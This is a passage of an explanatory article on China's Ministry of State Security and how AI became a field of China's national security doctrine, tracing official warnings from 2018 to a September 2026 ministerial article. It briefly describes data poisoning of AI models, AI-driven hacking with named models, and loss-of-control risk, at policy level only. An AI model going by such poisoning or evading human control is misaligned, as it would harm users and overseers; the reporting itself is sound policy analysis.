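# China's Ministry of State Security and AI within the Overall National Security Concept

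## The ministry, the security concept and how AI came under it

China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the country's main civilian intelligence and counterintelligence service. Since 2023 it has also warned the public about artificial intelligence (AI), which it presents as one field of the Overall National Security Concept. Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Communist Party, introduced this doctrine in 2014. Party leaders, rather than the ministry, brought AI into the doctrine. They had linked AI to national security by 2018 and counted it among the doctrine's fields by April 2022. They rank political security, meaning the Party's hold on power, above every other field.

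### The ministry and its mandate

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) catches foreign spies, collects intelligence and guards against what the Party regards as attempts to subvert its rule. It formally belongs to the State Council, China's cabinet. Its legal basis lies in counterespionage, according to an introductory note to the current National Security Law, *中华人民共和国国家安全法* (2015), from the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature. The first National Security Law, from 1993, dealt mainly with the duties of the state security organs, particularly their work against spies. Legislators repealed it in November 2014, when they adopted a separate Counter-Espionage Law. In July 2015 they gave the old title to a much broader law, with 84 articles and tasks in 11 fields, including culture and technology.

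Part of this change is hard to see in English because translators render 国家安全 as "state security" in the ministry's name (国家安全部) but as "national security" in the doctrine and the law. In the title of a 1993 statute, the term meant more or less the work of that one ministry. Since 2015 it has also covered much that the ministry does not run, such as the food supply and the financial system.

On security matters, the ministry answers to the Party before it answers to the cabinet. The top body is the Central National Security Commission, chaired by Xi, which the Party's Central Committee decided to create in 2013 to centralise its control of security work. The ministry and the commission have shared senior staff. Chen Wenqing, then the minister, explained the concept in the Party journal *Qiushi* in April 2022, and signed the article both as minister and as the deputy director who ran the commission's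 office day to day. China University of Mining and Technology included the article in *五月份二级单位党组织中心组、党支部和教职工理论学习资料汇编* (2022), a packet of readings for staff study sessions. Chen Wenqing's successor as minister, Chen Yixin, reviewed the doctrine's first ten years in *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*. He counted the 2020 security law for Hong Kong and more formal national security education among the doctrine's achievements, and called for greater technological self-reliance.

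The ministry explains the Overall National Security Concept but does not administer everything in it. Chen Wenqing himself wrote in *Qiushi* that national security is by no means the duty of a single department. The main regulator of AI, for example, is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online content, data and generative AI services.

### The Overall National Security Concept

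Xi set out the concept on 15 April 2014, at the commission's first plenary meeting. Its Chinese name is 总体国家安全观, and translators also use "holistic" or "comprehensive" instead of "overall". The second chapter of the State Council Information Office's *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025) gives an authoritative definition. *Key role of national security stressed* (Cui, 2025) described the document as China's first white paper on national security.

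The definition gives each kind of security a role. The people's safety is the purpose, political security the root and economic security the base. Military, technological, cultural and social security serve as guarantees, and international security as a support. Technological security was added later. The 2014 wording, as Chen Wenqing quoted it, listed only military, cultural and social security as guarantees. The definition then names pairs of goals that officials must balance, such as external and internal security, or China's own security and that of other countries. The first pair is development and security. "Coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全) is now a standard Party phrase, meaning that neither growth nor security may be pursued at the other's expense, and it recurs in almost everything Chinese officials write about AI.

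Under the concept, the core of political security is the security of state power and the political system, and its most basic requirement is to preserve the Communist Party's leadership and the socialist system. The State Council Information Office called political security the "lifeline" of national security and argued that without it China would fall apart and the people's long-term interests would have no protection.

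The doctrine's purpose is the people, but its ranking puts the Party's rule first, which creates an obvious tension. The official position is that the two cannot conflict because the Party, the people and the country form an inseparable whole. For anyone who doubts that premise, the two goals may well conflict, and the doctrine's only guidance for that case is the ranking. An April 2022 commentary, translated into English by CSIS, a Washington think tank, summarizes the official view: political security is fundamental, the people's security is the purpose, the national interest is the norm, and the essence of the concept is holding the three together.

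Given this ranking, the white paper also commits officials to plan security in all other domains from the standpoint of political security, and to block the channels through which a risk in one domain turns into a risk in another. The Chinese text calls this "cross-infection" (交叉感染). The worst outcome is for a non-political risk to become a political one. For AI, officials would sort cases under this principle by what they might lead to. The same software may produce a forged video that cheats a pensioner out of her savings, which is a matter for the police, and one that turns a crowd against the local government, which is a question of political security.

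In 2014 Xi named 11 kinds of security: political, territorial, military, economic, cultural, social, technological, information, ecological, resource and nuclear. The white paper lists 20. It drops "information" and adds finance, cyberspace, food, overseas interests, space, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology, artificial intelligence and data. AI is nineteenth, between biology and data. The usual figure of "about twenty" is correct for the fields the official text names, but the list in the Chinese text ends with the equivalent of "and many other fields", and the same sentence provides for constant adjustment as society develops.

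Because officials can add new fields to the Overall National Security Concept at will, it is open to the charge that it turns everything into a security problem. The State Council Information Office anticipated this charge in its white paper and denied it, writing that comprehensive security pursues neither over-securitisation nor absolute security. But the white paper contains no test for when a subject should stay off the list of security fields, and the list has so far grown. The requirement to balance security against development is a more practical limit, because it is part of the doctrine and ministries with an interest in growth can cite it.

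### How AI joined the list

AI's path into the doctrine began in October 2018, when the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, devoted one of its regular study sessions to the state and prospects of AI and how to develop it. Xi told his colleagues to step up the assessment and prevention of AI's potential risks, to protect the people's interests and national security, and to ensure that AI is "safe, reliable, controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). *智启新潮护安澜* (2026), a review of cybersecurity policy in the magazine *China Cyberspace* (中国网信杂志), presents this passage as the earliest of Xi's statements on AI risk. In 2018, 安全 referred to a quality that AI systems ought to have. Xi said that AI might harm national security, but he did not make AI a field of national security in its own right.

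That step is visible three years later in the Politburo's review of the National Security Strategy for 2021–2025, held on 18 November 2021. In the official readout, Xinhua's *中共中央政治局召开会议* (2021), the leaders insist that political security come first and call for defending state power, the political system and ideology against infiltration and subversion. Industry, finance, food, energy and social stability come next. AI appears after these, in a sentence that calls first for continued control of the coronavirus epidemic and then for faster improvement in the governance of "biosecurity, cyber security, data security and artificial intelligence security", as translated in *Politburo meeting* (2021) by Neican, a newsletter on Chinese policy.

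A single mention, last in a list of four, is weak evidence that the leadership was worried about AI in particular. Neican read the document as mainly about regime security, and the order of topics supports that reading. The mention does show that "AI security" (人工智能安全) had become a named area that the state had to govern, on a par with biosecurity. The call for faster improvement implies that the leaders considered existing capacity inadequate.

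AI was on the formal list of national security fields by April 2022, when Chen Wenqing's *Qiushi* article gave the same 20 fields as the 2025 white paper, in the same order. An earlier list may exist, so AI may have been added before then. Chen also grouped AI with cyberspace, data, biology, space, the deep sea and the polar regions as "new-type fields" in which he said China's security capabilities had kept growing. As minister of state security, he was describing AI to Party readers as a field of national security a year before his ministry began to warn the general public about it.

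Legislation followed more slowly. Ten years after the 2015 law, Shen Chunyao, who heads the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, reviewed the country's national security legislation in an article included in Tracking People's Daily's *Shen Chunyao on the Future of China's National Security Legislative System*. Of the 306 laws in force, more than 40 concerned national security and 19 cited the Overall National Security Concept by name. Cyberspace, data, biosecurity and nuclear safety each had its own law. He mentioned AI only as one of the technologies for which legislators still needed to study how to coordinate development and security. They made a start in October 2025 by amending the Cybersecurity Law, which now supports basic research on AI and requires stronger risk monitoring and security supervision, according to 中国网信杂志.

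### One word for safety and security

All of these statements turn on the word 安全, which means both "safety" and "security". English speakers who work on AI usually keep the two apart. AI safety concerns harm that a system causes through error, misuse or loss of control. AI security concerns protection against an adversary who wants to steal the system, break into it or turn it against its owner. Chinese has one word for both, and Xi's 2018 demand, 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控, allows two translations:

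- "Ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable."
- "Ensure that AI is secure, reliable and controllable."

The first could come from an engineer worried about malfunctions, and the second from a counterintelligence officer. The Chinese sentence can mean either, and a Chinese official does not need to choose, because the doctrine covers both.

Official translators render 安全 as "safety" or "security" depending on the context. In the preface to its white paper, the State Council Information Office describes China's approach as "centered on the safety of the people, grounded in political security", where the Chinese has 安全 both times. The same word covers food and drug safety, workplace accidents and the fight against "color revolutions", all of which the white paper treats as parts of national security. Xinhua's English summary, reproduced in Erickson (2025), *New White Paper*, has "the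 safety and reliability of emerging fields", where "security" would be equally defensible.

Translating 安全 as either "safety" or "security" can mislead. Someone who reads "AI safety" in a Chinese document may think it is about runaway systems when it is about foreign espionage, while someone who reads "AI security" may miss a real concern about accidents. The problem is worst with the "AI safety supervision system" (人工智能安全监管制度) that the Central Committee called for in July 2024, because the phrase does not indicate which dangers the supervisors are to look for. In the ministry's own texts, the examples are the safest guide to whether the danger comes from the machine, its user or a foreign power.

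### National Security Education Day

The Party wanted both officials and the public to learn the doctrine. The 2015 National Security Law made 15 April, the date of Xi's speech, National Security Education Day. The first was held in 2016, when Xi called on the whole Party and all of society to take part. The eleventh was held in April 2026.

Government departments at every level take part, along with schools, universities, companies, villages and urban neighbourhoods. The Ministry of Education organises a shared national security lesson for university students across the country. Customs officers visit classrooms to explain the danger of imported pests, and local officials go door to door. The state security organs honour citizens who have helped them, and the press runs stories about fishermen who hauled up foreign listening devices and handed them in. The Party also times publications for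 the day. On 15 April 2022, its propaganda department and the commission's office published an official study outline of the concept (Mo, 2022, *CPC book lauds holistic view of national security*).

Most of this is broad civic education, but it has a narrower place in the doctrine. The State Council Information Office discusses public education on national security under the heading of infiltration, sabotage, subversion and separatism by hostile forces, and the stated aim in the Chinese text is to build a "people's line of defence" (人民防线). On this view, alert citizens are part of counterintelligence because they notice and report odd requests or suspicious devices. That makes the day a natural occasion for the ministry, whose job is to catch spies, to address the public about AI and other subjects.

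## First warnings and the Third Plenum decision, 2023 to 2024

### The ministry's WeChat account

The ministry opened a public account on WeChat, China's main messaging and blogging app, on 31 July 2023. In September it posted dozens of articles, some on Sundays, and 36 of its articles reached 100,000 reads, the highest count WeChat displays. Nearly 30 per cent of the posts dealt with past or present American intelligence operations in China. These figures come from the South China Morning Post article *China spy agency widens remit as well as reach with WeChat*.

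Xie Maosong, a researcher at Tsinghua University, called the ministry's account predominantly a propaganda channel. He thought the ministry wanted to promote Xi's security concept and make the public more alert to spies, whereas American agencies use social media for practical purposes such as recruitment. He also thought the minister, Chen Yixin, had influenced it, because Chen had run a similar campaign in his previous post at the Party's top law enforcement commission. Sheena Chestnut Greitens of the University of Texas linked the account to two events earlier in 2023: the Central National Security Commission's approval in May of a document on strengthening national security education, and the revision of the Counter-Espionage Law, which now requires security agencies to mobilise the people against espionage. Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a Party newspaper, thought the ministry wanted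 a bigger voice inside China, but he doubted that its posts signalled any change in foreign policy, which Xi decides.

Under any of these explanations, a post about AI on this channel is public education in support of the doctrine. It has no legal force and is a poor guide to what the ministry's analysts think in private.

### The article of November 2023

In September 2023, Chen Yixin wrote that technologies such as AI had brought new and greater uncertainties for security, according to Cai's *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology*. The ministry discussed the subject at length in an article on 16 November, the day after Xi and President Joe Biden met in San Francisco and, by the Chinese account, agreed to cooperate on AI governance. The law firm Akin's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) translates the article's title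 as "How to Resolve the National Security Challenges Brought by Artificial Intelligence".

The ministry acknowledged that AI had created great opportunities in finance, healthcare, transport and manufacturing. It warned that the technology could soon change China's security landscape profoundly, and set out five risks. The fullest English account of them is *Chinese authority warns AI may greatly alter national security landscape* (2023), published by Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper.

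AI makes the old crimes of data theft and cyberattack easier. Thieves could use it to steal large amounts of sensitive information, and hackers could use it to launch covert attacks on chosen targets anywhere, at any time. These risks belong under data and cyberspace in the list of security fields.

The economic risk does not depend on an attacker. The ministry described AI as to some extent an "efficient substitute" for human labour, and warned that it could therefore affect economic security, social security and even political security. "Social security" here means public order and stability, not pensions. Global Times does not report the steps in between, but the sequence matches what the doctrine calls cross-infection: machines displace workers, unemployment causes discontent, and people direct that discontent at the government.

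Data poisoning is an attack on the AI system itself. A model learns its behaviour from examples, so an attacker who slips malicious examples into the training data can make it misbehave without touching its code. The ministry said that poisoned data in a smart car's system could cause traffic accidents, and that poisoned data working through the media could sway public sentiment. The target of these attacks falls under the field of AI security, but the traffic accidents would fall under social security and the change in public sentiment potentially under political security.

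On military security, the ministry wrote about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. It argued that automatic target recognition and remote operation would help conceal who had launched an attack. A state that cannot identify its attacker has trouble deterring it or responding to it. The ministry also expected AI to link networks, commanders and operators more closely, making strikes more precise and extending their range.

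Four of these five risks involve someone using AI to do harm or tampering with it, and the other is job loss. As the press reported them, none involves an AI system escaping its operators' control, which was by then a prominent worry among AI scientists in China and abroad. The focus on human actors is natural for a counterintelligence service, whose work starts with identifying the adversary. The risks were also hypothetical, in that the press accounts mention no actual case.

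As remedies, the ministry called for clearer laws to protect privacy and data, for global governance and international technical cooperation, and, in Cai's account, for a crackdown on crime. It urged AI companies and individuals to become more security-conscious. It also wanted China to seize the strategic initiative in developing AI, so it did not propose slowing the technology down for the sake of security. The call for global governance followed the official line, since Beijing had published its Global AI Governance Initiative the month before.

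### The tenth anniversary, April 2024

Five months later, AI was still a minor theme for the minister, Chen Yixin. His essay on ten years of the Overall National Security Concept came out in *Qiushi* on 15 April 2024, National Security Education Day. He named AI as a danger once, in a passage on controlling risks in every field, where he told officials to strengthen traditional security, such as politics, the economy, the military and territory, and to control "non-traditional" risks, such as biology, data and AI. He did not describe any of the AI risks his ministry had set out in November. The main tasks he gave the state security organs were to fight subversion, hegemony, separatism, terrorism and espionage, and he did not mention AI in connection with any of them.

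He gave more space to his own service's use of technology. He wrote that the state security organs should gather massive amounts of data, make good use of computing power, devise advanced algorithms and move faster on "intelligent" development (智能化), the usual official term for adopting AI and automation.

In the essay, Chen also wanted the ministry to use Education Day and its own WeChat account to tell vivid stories about its "mysterious" work. He did not suggest AI as a subject for either.

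### The Third Plenum's clause on AI

The Party leadership gave AI safety much greater standing at the Central Committee's Third Plenum, held from 15 to 18 July 2024. The plenum adopted a Decision with some 300 reform measures to complete by 2029. One sentence reads 加强网络安全体制建设,建立人工智能安全监管制度 ("strengthen the cybersecurity system and establish an AI safety supervision system"). In the official English version, released by Xinhua, the second clause is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

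*Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, by Bit Wise, compares the Decision's four mentions of AI. Two concern economic policy. One lists AI among the strategic industries that the state should promote, and the other lists it among subjects for international cooperation under the Belt and Road Initiative. The remaining two concern control and appear in separate chapters.

| | AI safety clause | Generative AI line |
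|---|---|---|
| Chinese text | 建立人工智能安全监管制度 | 完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制 |
| Literal translation | Establish an AI safety supervision system | Improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI |
| Chapter | XIII, on national security | X, on culture |
| Item | 51, on public safety governance | 40, on cyberspace governance |
| Neighbouring subjects | Disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, biosafety, cybersecurity | Online content, public opinion, protection of minors |

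The Central Committee also used different verbs. It wanted to "establish" the safety supervision system but to "improve" the management of generative AI, because rules for generative AI already existed. Since July 2023, developers of public chatbots and image generators had had to register them with the government, and they registered 238 systems in 2024, according to *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI.

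### What "safety" means in the clause

The Central Committee did not define the AI dangers it had in mind, and analysts have read the clause in several ways. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, concluded that it refers to large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to industrial accidents or epidemics, because it follows items on disasters, food and drugs, and biosafety. He was confident that it does not refer to what chatbots may say, because the Decision covers that elsewhere. Concordia AI likewise saw AI safety grouped with natural disasters and biological security, and noted that the official translation uses "safety" where some earlier documents used "security".

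Some early readers nevertheless thought the Decision showed that Beijing still regarded AI mainly as a problem of content. The tests that a chatbot had to pass before registration gave this view some support, since they dealt largely with forbidden content and discrimination. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) also connected the two lines, presenting the supervision system as a step towards managing generative AI better. It then turned to the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee under the CAC issued that September, for signs of the system's likely form. The Framework covers threats to "ideological security", but also crime, leaks of state secrets and, at the end of a long list, AI that competes with humans for control.

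A stronger interpretation is that the leadership had begun to worry about severe risks from the most advanced AI, such as loss of control. Official commentaries are mixed on this. According to Sheehan, an explainer that accompanied the Decision mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, but not the extreme risks that Western researchers discuss. A later opinion article in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, came closer, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models controllable. A Party study guide, in Concordia AI's summary, said that safety must not be sacrificed for development and urged preventive measures. This emphasizes safety within the usual formula of coordinating development and security, but does not identify a particular danger.

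In *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, Zhang and Li (2025) of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences defended the clause's supervision system both as a necessary response to AI risks and as a way to remove institutional obstacles and release new economic growth. They wanted government to lead, with markets and communities sharing in the work.

The text best supports the public safety reading. All of item 51 is about preventing accidents and emergencies, and 监管, the word for "supervision", is the ordinary term for regulating banks or food producers. Content control fits badly because the drafters covered it elsewhere. Severe AI risk is compatible with the clause, since a system that could cause a catastrophe would belong on a list of disasters, but the wording doesn't require that reading. The clause was a significant step even on the narrower reading.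 One specialist told China Media Project that no policy document at this level had referred directly to AI safety before.

The AI clause comes under public safety in item 51, which is part of the national security chapter and so still within the security doctrine. The chapter covers foreign threats separately in item 53, which deals with sanctions, foreign interference and risks to Chinese interests overseas. The Central Committee grouped AI with the hazards that civilian regulators handle. It did not name a body to run the new system, but the CAC soon began to speak for it. In August 2024 the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, explained the plenum's meaning for cyberspace in an interview and promised to hold the safety bottom line through standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. In September 2026 the magazine *China Cyberspace* listed the clause among new strategic tasks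 "in the field of cybersecurity". The clause's wording lends some support to that classification, because it mentions AI safety and cybersecurity in the same sentence.

The Ministry of State Security was less visible. It published a new warning about AI three months after the plenum, but the press account mentions neither the plenum nor a supervision system. This is weak evidence about the ministry's attitude, since it may have used the clause in other publications or internal work. It does suggest that the ministry did not need the clause to justify speaking about AI, which the doctrine already gave it grounds to do.

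### The post of October 2024

The new warning appeared on 15 October 2024 and concerned tools that ordinary people use. According to Global Times' *China's Ministry of State Security warns of risks posed by AI* (2024), the ministry warned that programs that generate conversation or text can collect and store what users type, so private data may leak. It also warned that AI can infer secrets that nobody typed in. Suppose an engineer at a defence institute asks a chatbot to polish a travel request, a parts list and a note to a colleague. None of these is classified, but together they may reveal what the institute is building. The ministry was worried that foreign intelligence agencies might collect or steal data on people who handle confidential matters.

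It went on to four other dangers:

- Criminals can use AI to produce false text, pictures and video in bulk, for fraud or for rumours that damage state security and China's image.
- Hackers who take over smart home devices or connected cars can record conversations, travel routes and the surrounding geography.
- Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to write more convincing phishing messages, which trick staff at sensitive institutions into giving up access or information.
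- Recommendation systems learn a user's habits and then supply more of the same, and "foreign hostile forces" may exploit the resulting echo chambers to mislead opinion and spread their ideology.

Eleven months later, at least as the newspaper reported the post, the ministry no longer mentioned autonomous weapons, job losses, data poisoning, or the programme of laws and global governance. It wrote instead about chatbots, cars and news feeds, and linked each to a risk that readers could recognise. In 2023 it had written mostly of hackers and attackers in general, but in 2024 it named foreign intelligence agencies and hostile forces. It presented AI-assisted phishing against Chinese institutions as already under way, though the newspaper's account gives no case, date or country by which to check the claim.

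Political security had also become more prominent in the ministry's warnings. In 2023 the ministry warned that job losses could eventually threaten political security, as could poisoned data in the media. By October 2024 it was warning that a foreign power could use a recommendation algorithm to influence the beliefs of Chinese internet users directly. The same fear had appeared in academic writing on AI and national security. Yang Xiaoguang and Chen Kaihua, two scholars at institutions of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, listed ideology among five classes of AI risk in an essay that Backer (2024) reposted in *To Serve Man* in August. They saw the danger in the models themselves, whose training data may carry foreign political values to young users, and proposed that the public learn to check AI output against several sources. The ministry, by contrast, was concerned with who might be steering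 the system. It called for vigilance against foreign agents, a task for which it already had a mandate and, since 2023, a mass audience.

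## Education Days, ministry posts and the minister's article, 2025 to 2026

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, discussed AI in one passage of his April 2024 essay on the security concept, then devoted a whole article to it in September 2026. Between the two, the Politburo held a study session on AI, the government published its white paper on national security, and the ministry kept posting warnings on WeChat.

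### Education Days, the white paper and the posts of 2025

The tenth National Security Education Day, in April 2025, had its own anniversary as the theme. The theme for April 2026 was coordinating development and security for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030. Neither theme mentions AI, but Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), which introduces the minister's September article, links better AI governance to the plan's reforms of the national security system.

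On 25 April 2025, ten days after that year's Education Day, Xi presided over a Politburo study session and gave the instructions on AI that Chen later repeated. He called for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). Most of Xinhua's report covered industrial policy. Xi wanted China to mobilise resources nationwide, rely on its own technology and give priority to practical applications.

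The white paper followed on 12 May. In the chapter on how security supports China's modernisation, the State Council Information Office put emerging fields under the last of five headings, 确保新兴领域安全可靠 ("ensure that emerging fields are safe and reliable"). The earlier headings cover the Party's rule and the socialist system, then public wellbeing, economic development, and territory and maritime rights. AI is also near the end of the white paper's list of 20 security fields. The heading reuses "safe" and "reliable", two of the three words Xi had applied to AI in 2018.

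On WeChat, the ministry called AI a "hidden weapon" in July 2025 and warned about corrupted training data in August. The Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington, studied the year's 269 posts and accused the ministry of sensationalism. The accusation fits the July wording, which makes a technology with mostly civilian uses sound like an enemy's tool. It fits the August warning less well, because bad training data is a real weakness that the ministry had already raised in 2023. A better criticism is that the ministry's AI warnings seldom include a case that outsiders can check. Press accounts of the 2023 article and the October 2024 post include no such case.

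### The minister's article of September 2026

Chen's article appeared on Sunday, 13 September 2026, in *China Cyberspace*, the magazine of the CAC, China's main AI regulator. Stan (2026) noted in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* that Chen signed it as both minister and Party secretary of the ministry. The magazine's likely readers are officials and companies that deal with internet policy. It also posted the article on its WeChat account, and Caixin carried it the same evening.

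The title mentions both a "security barrier" for AI and its "orderly development", and the article begins with development. Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and a new arena for rivalry among major powers. He then quotes Xi's instruction to advance AI research, industry and applications, improve regulation and "firmly retain the initiative" in both developing and governing AI.

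Chen sorts Xi's guidance into eight aspects. They open with AI's strategic position, the policy for developing it and the values it should serve, in the English translation by Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*:

- **Strategic position.** AI drives progress in other fields, so the state must treat it as a strategic industry and include it in the overall plan for national development.
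- **Development policy.** Chen repeats the April 2025 programme of nationwide mobilisation, self-reliance and practical applications. He describes innovation as the primary driving force and security as the baseline requirement.
- **Values.** AI should serve the wellbeing of all humanity and help with everyday problems in areas such as education and healthcare.

This opening is notably pro-growth for the head of a counterintelligence service. Chen treats security as a minimum standard for AI development, with the stated purpose of keeping that development healthy. This position follows from the formula of coordinating development and security. It lets him ask for safeguards but leaves him little room to ask for less AI or slower progress. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, discussed the article alongside Beijing's dismissal of American proposals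 for a slowdown. The two positions are consistent because Chen regards falling behind as a danger in itself.

### The six risks

**Political security** comes first, as it does in the doctrine. According to the Chinese text in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长:人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), Chen warns that hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-generated text and pictures, and automated commenters to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. He calls this a war over public opinion and "cognitive warfare" (认知战), the official term for hostile attempts to shape what a population believes. He says this directly threatens China's political system and ideology.

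Chen's evidence is about how widely Chinese people use AI. By June 2026, AI products had more than 500 million users in China, and models handled over 140 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. That is about 280,000 tokens per user per day, far more than people type or read, so much of the traffic probably comes from software running on its own. The figures are evidence that AI has spread quickly, but not that anyone has used it to turn Chinese opinion against the Party, and Chen cites no such campaign.

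**Cyberattack** is the risk that drew the most attention abroad, because Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He presents them as signs that AI is making it faster to find software flaws and write malicious code. In his account, cybersecurity has entered a phase in which attackers find flaws on an industrial scale, attack and defence are automated, and AI is used against AI. He says some countries and organisations can now find these flaws, link them into a route through a network and complete complex hacking tasks. Attackers therefore need less skill and money, which he says puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

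Martin (2026) pointed out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. His view of the models' capabilities is widely shared. Anthropic restricted access to an early version of Mythos in April 2026, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that advanced AI could reshape cyber operations within months. Martin reported that reported flaws had since reached record numbers, without a proportionate rise in attacks.

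Chen's article does not discuss China's own hacking. Days before it appeared, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search for software flaws and found several previously unknown ones in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The case supports Chen's claim that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs.

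Espionage and leaks are closest to the ministry's daily work. Chen says that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to crawl the web, mine data and build profiles of people, in search of state data, trade secrets and private information. He also blames Chinese users who send sensitive material abroad by putting it into foreign AI products, and warns that outsiders may be able to remotely control open-source agent tools such as the popular "lobster". In October 2024, the ministry had warned of the danger of typing private information into AI programs. The emphasis on foreign products implies a simpler remedy, which is to use Chinese ones, at least for sensitive work.

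**Technological monopoly** concerns what other governments do to China. Chen writes that certain countries use their lead in AI theory, model design and computing power to hold others back through trade blacklists, export controls, dominance over industry standards and closed-source products. He says they justify these measures as "safeguarding national security". He is clearly referring to American controls on advanced chips, though he does not name the United States in this passage.

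Chen's criticism of foreign governments is much the same as one that critics make of China's own doctrine, that it turns too many subjects into security problems. He then counts those governments' behaviour as a threat to China's national security. He could fairly reply that a country cut off from chips has a real security problem, whatever the motive for the controls, but the US government can defend the controls in similar terms.

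**Social governance** is the only risk on the list that does not depend on a foreign adversary. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data may amplify existing prejudices. Misuse of personal information may destroy users' trust, and it may be hard to say who is responsible for automated decisions. Chen adds that AI develops faster than law, ethics and regulation can adapt. This passage reads like the work of a civilian regulator, and it is the closest on the list to what English speakers usually mean by AI ethics.

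The last risk is **warfare**. Chen argues that whichever side uses algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative in battle. He writes that in the US-Israeli conflict with Iran, AI combined intelligence reports, supported decisions, recognised targets, assisted in combat and shaped perceptions, and that it is moving from a "supporting role" to a "key role". This is the only one of the six risks for which he cites an actual conflict. The passage is also an argument for building military AI, since the danger it describes is having worse algorithms than the enemy.

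### What changed since 2023

The six risks overlap with the five that the ministry listed in November 2023, but Chen ordered them differently and changed much of their content.

| Subject | November 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | A possible result of job losses or poisoned data | The first risk, from hostile forces using generative AI |
| Cyberattack | Covert attacks by hackers on chosen targets | Automated attacks, with two American models named |
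| Data theft | Large-scale theft of sensitive information | Collection by foreign spies, and leaks by Chinese users |
| Job losses | A separate risk | Not among the six |
| Data poisoning | A separate risk, with car accidents as an example | One cause of social bias |
| Foreign technology controls | Not among the five | A separate risk |
| Outdated laws | Clearer laws proposed as a remedy | Part of the risk to social governance |
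| Warfare | Autonomous weapons that conceal the attacker | AI for intelligence, targeting and decisions |

The list became more political and more concerned with rival states. Chen puts political security first and describes hostile forces attacking it directly, continuing a shift seen in the ministry's October 2024 post. He also adds technological monopoly, which brings the contest over chips and standards into a list that had covered attacks, accidents and jobs.

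The article's omission of job losses is harder to explain. AI was far more capable in 2026 than in 2023, so the risk remained. One possible reason is that the government was by then promoting AI throughout the economy. Cowhig describes the State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" initiative, which covers industry, consumer products, public services and government. A security minister who listed unemployment as a leading danger would have come close to criticising that policy. Chen may also have thought jobs were a matter for other ministries.

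None of the six risks concerns an AI system that escapes human control. The nearest passages cover automated decisions for which no one is clearly responsible, and automated cyberattacks. In those attacks, the danger is that the system does what the state or criminal operating it wants. The 2023 list had the same omission, but it was more conspicuous by September 2026. Xinhua reported that Xi had called in July for AI to always remain under human control, and the day after Chen's article, the CAC released a risk framework that names "loss of control" as a core risk.

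### The measures

Chen's main proposal is a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists its parts. He wants stronger security reviews, closer coordination among government departments, and an "AI security supervision platform" to monitor risks and give early warning. He also calls for faster progress on AI-specific laws covering research, development, use and oversight, and for more research on AI's basic principles, chips and software.

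The platform resembles the AI safety supervision system that the Third Plenum called for in 2024, but is narrower. It would collect information and issue warnings, while a supervision system also needs rules and an authority that can enforce them. The platform could be one component of such a system. In China Daily's account, Chen does not say who should run it, so it is unclear whether the ministry wants a larger role in supervising AI or only wants to receive the warnings.

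Chen is asking for more security reviews, which already exist for public AI services. His call for dedicated laws goes further, because China had so far dealt with AI mainly through regulations and an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law. Such laws would also address his complaint that the law has fallen behind. The research programme would address the complaint about foreign controls, because export bans would have much less effect if China could make its own advanced chips and basic software. The ministry therefore sees self-reliance as a security measure as well as an economic one.

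Internationally, Chen opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers", wants fair rules and open sharing of results, and calls AI an "international public good" that should help poorer countries catch up. This fits the strategy of Chinese AI companies, many of which publish their models for anyone to download. Martin noted that analysts see this practice partly as a way to spread Chinese technology and influence technical standards. Chen's position is less open at home, where he warns against sending data to foreign AI products and points to security flaws in a popular open-source tool.

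## How the ministry's view of AI compares with that of other Chinese bodies

The ministry warns mainly about spies, criminals and rival states using AI. China's other AI authorities work under the same security doctrine and use much of the same vocabulary, but each focuses on the dangers within its own area of responsibility.

| Body | Main source of danger | Powers | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
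| Ministry of State Security | Foreign spies, hostile forces and rival states | Counterespionage, public warnings | The public and officials |
| CAC and its standards committee, TC260 | Harmful content, misuse, and faults in AI systems | Binding rules, registration and removal of content (CAC); standards (TC260) | AI companies and online platforms |
| Industry ministry and its institute, CAICT | Weak technology and careless deployment | Industry standards and joint rules (ministry); tests and voluntary pledges (CAICT) | Developers and companies that use AI |
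| Foreign ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Technology barriers and unequal access to AI | Diplomacy (foreign ministry); economic planning and joint rules (NDRC) | Other governments, especially in developing countries |

### The CAC's rules and enforcement

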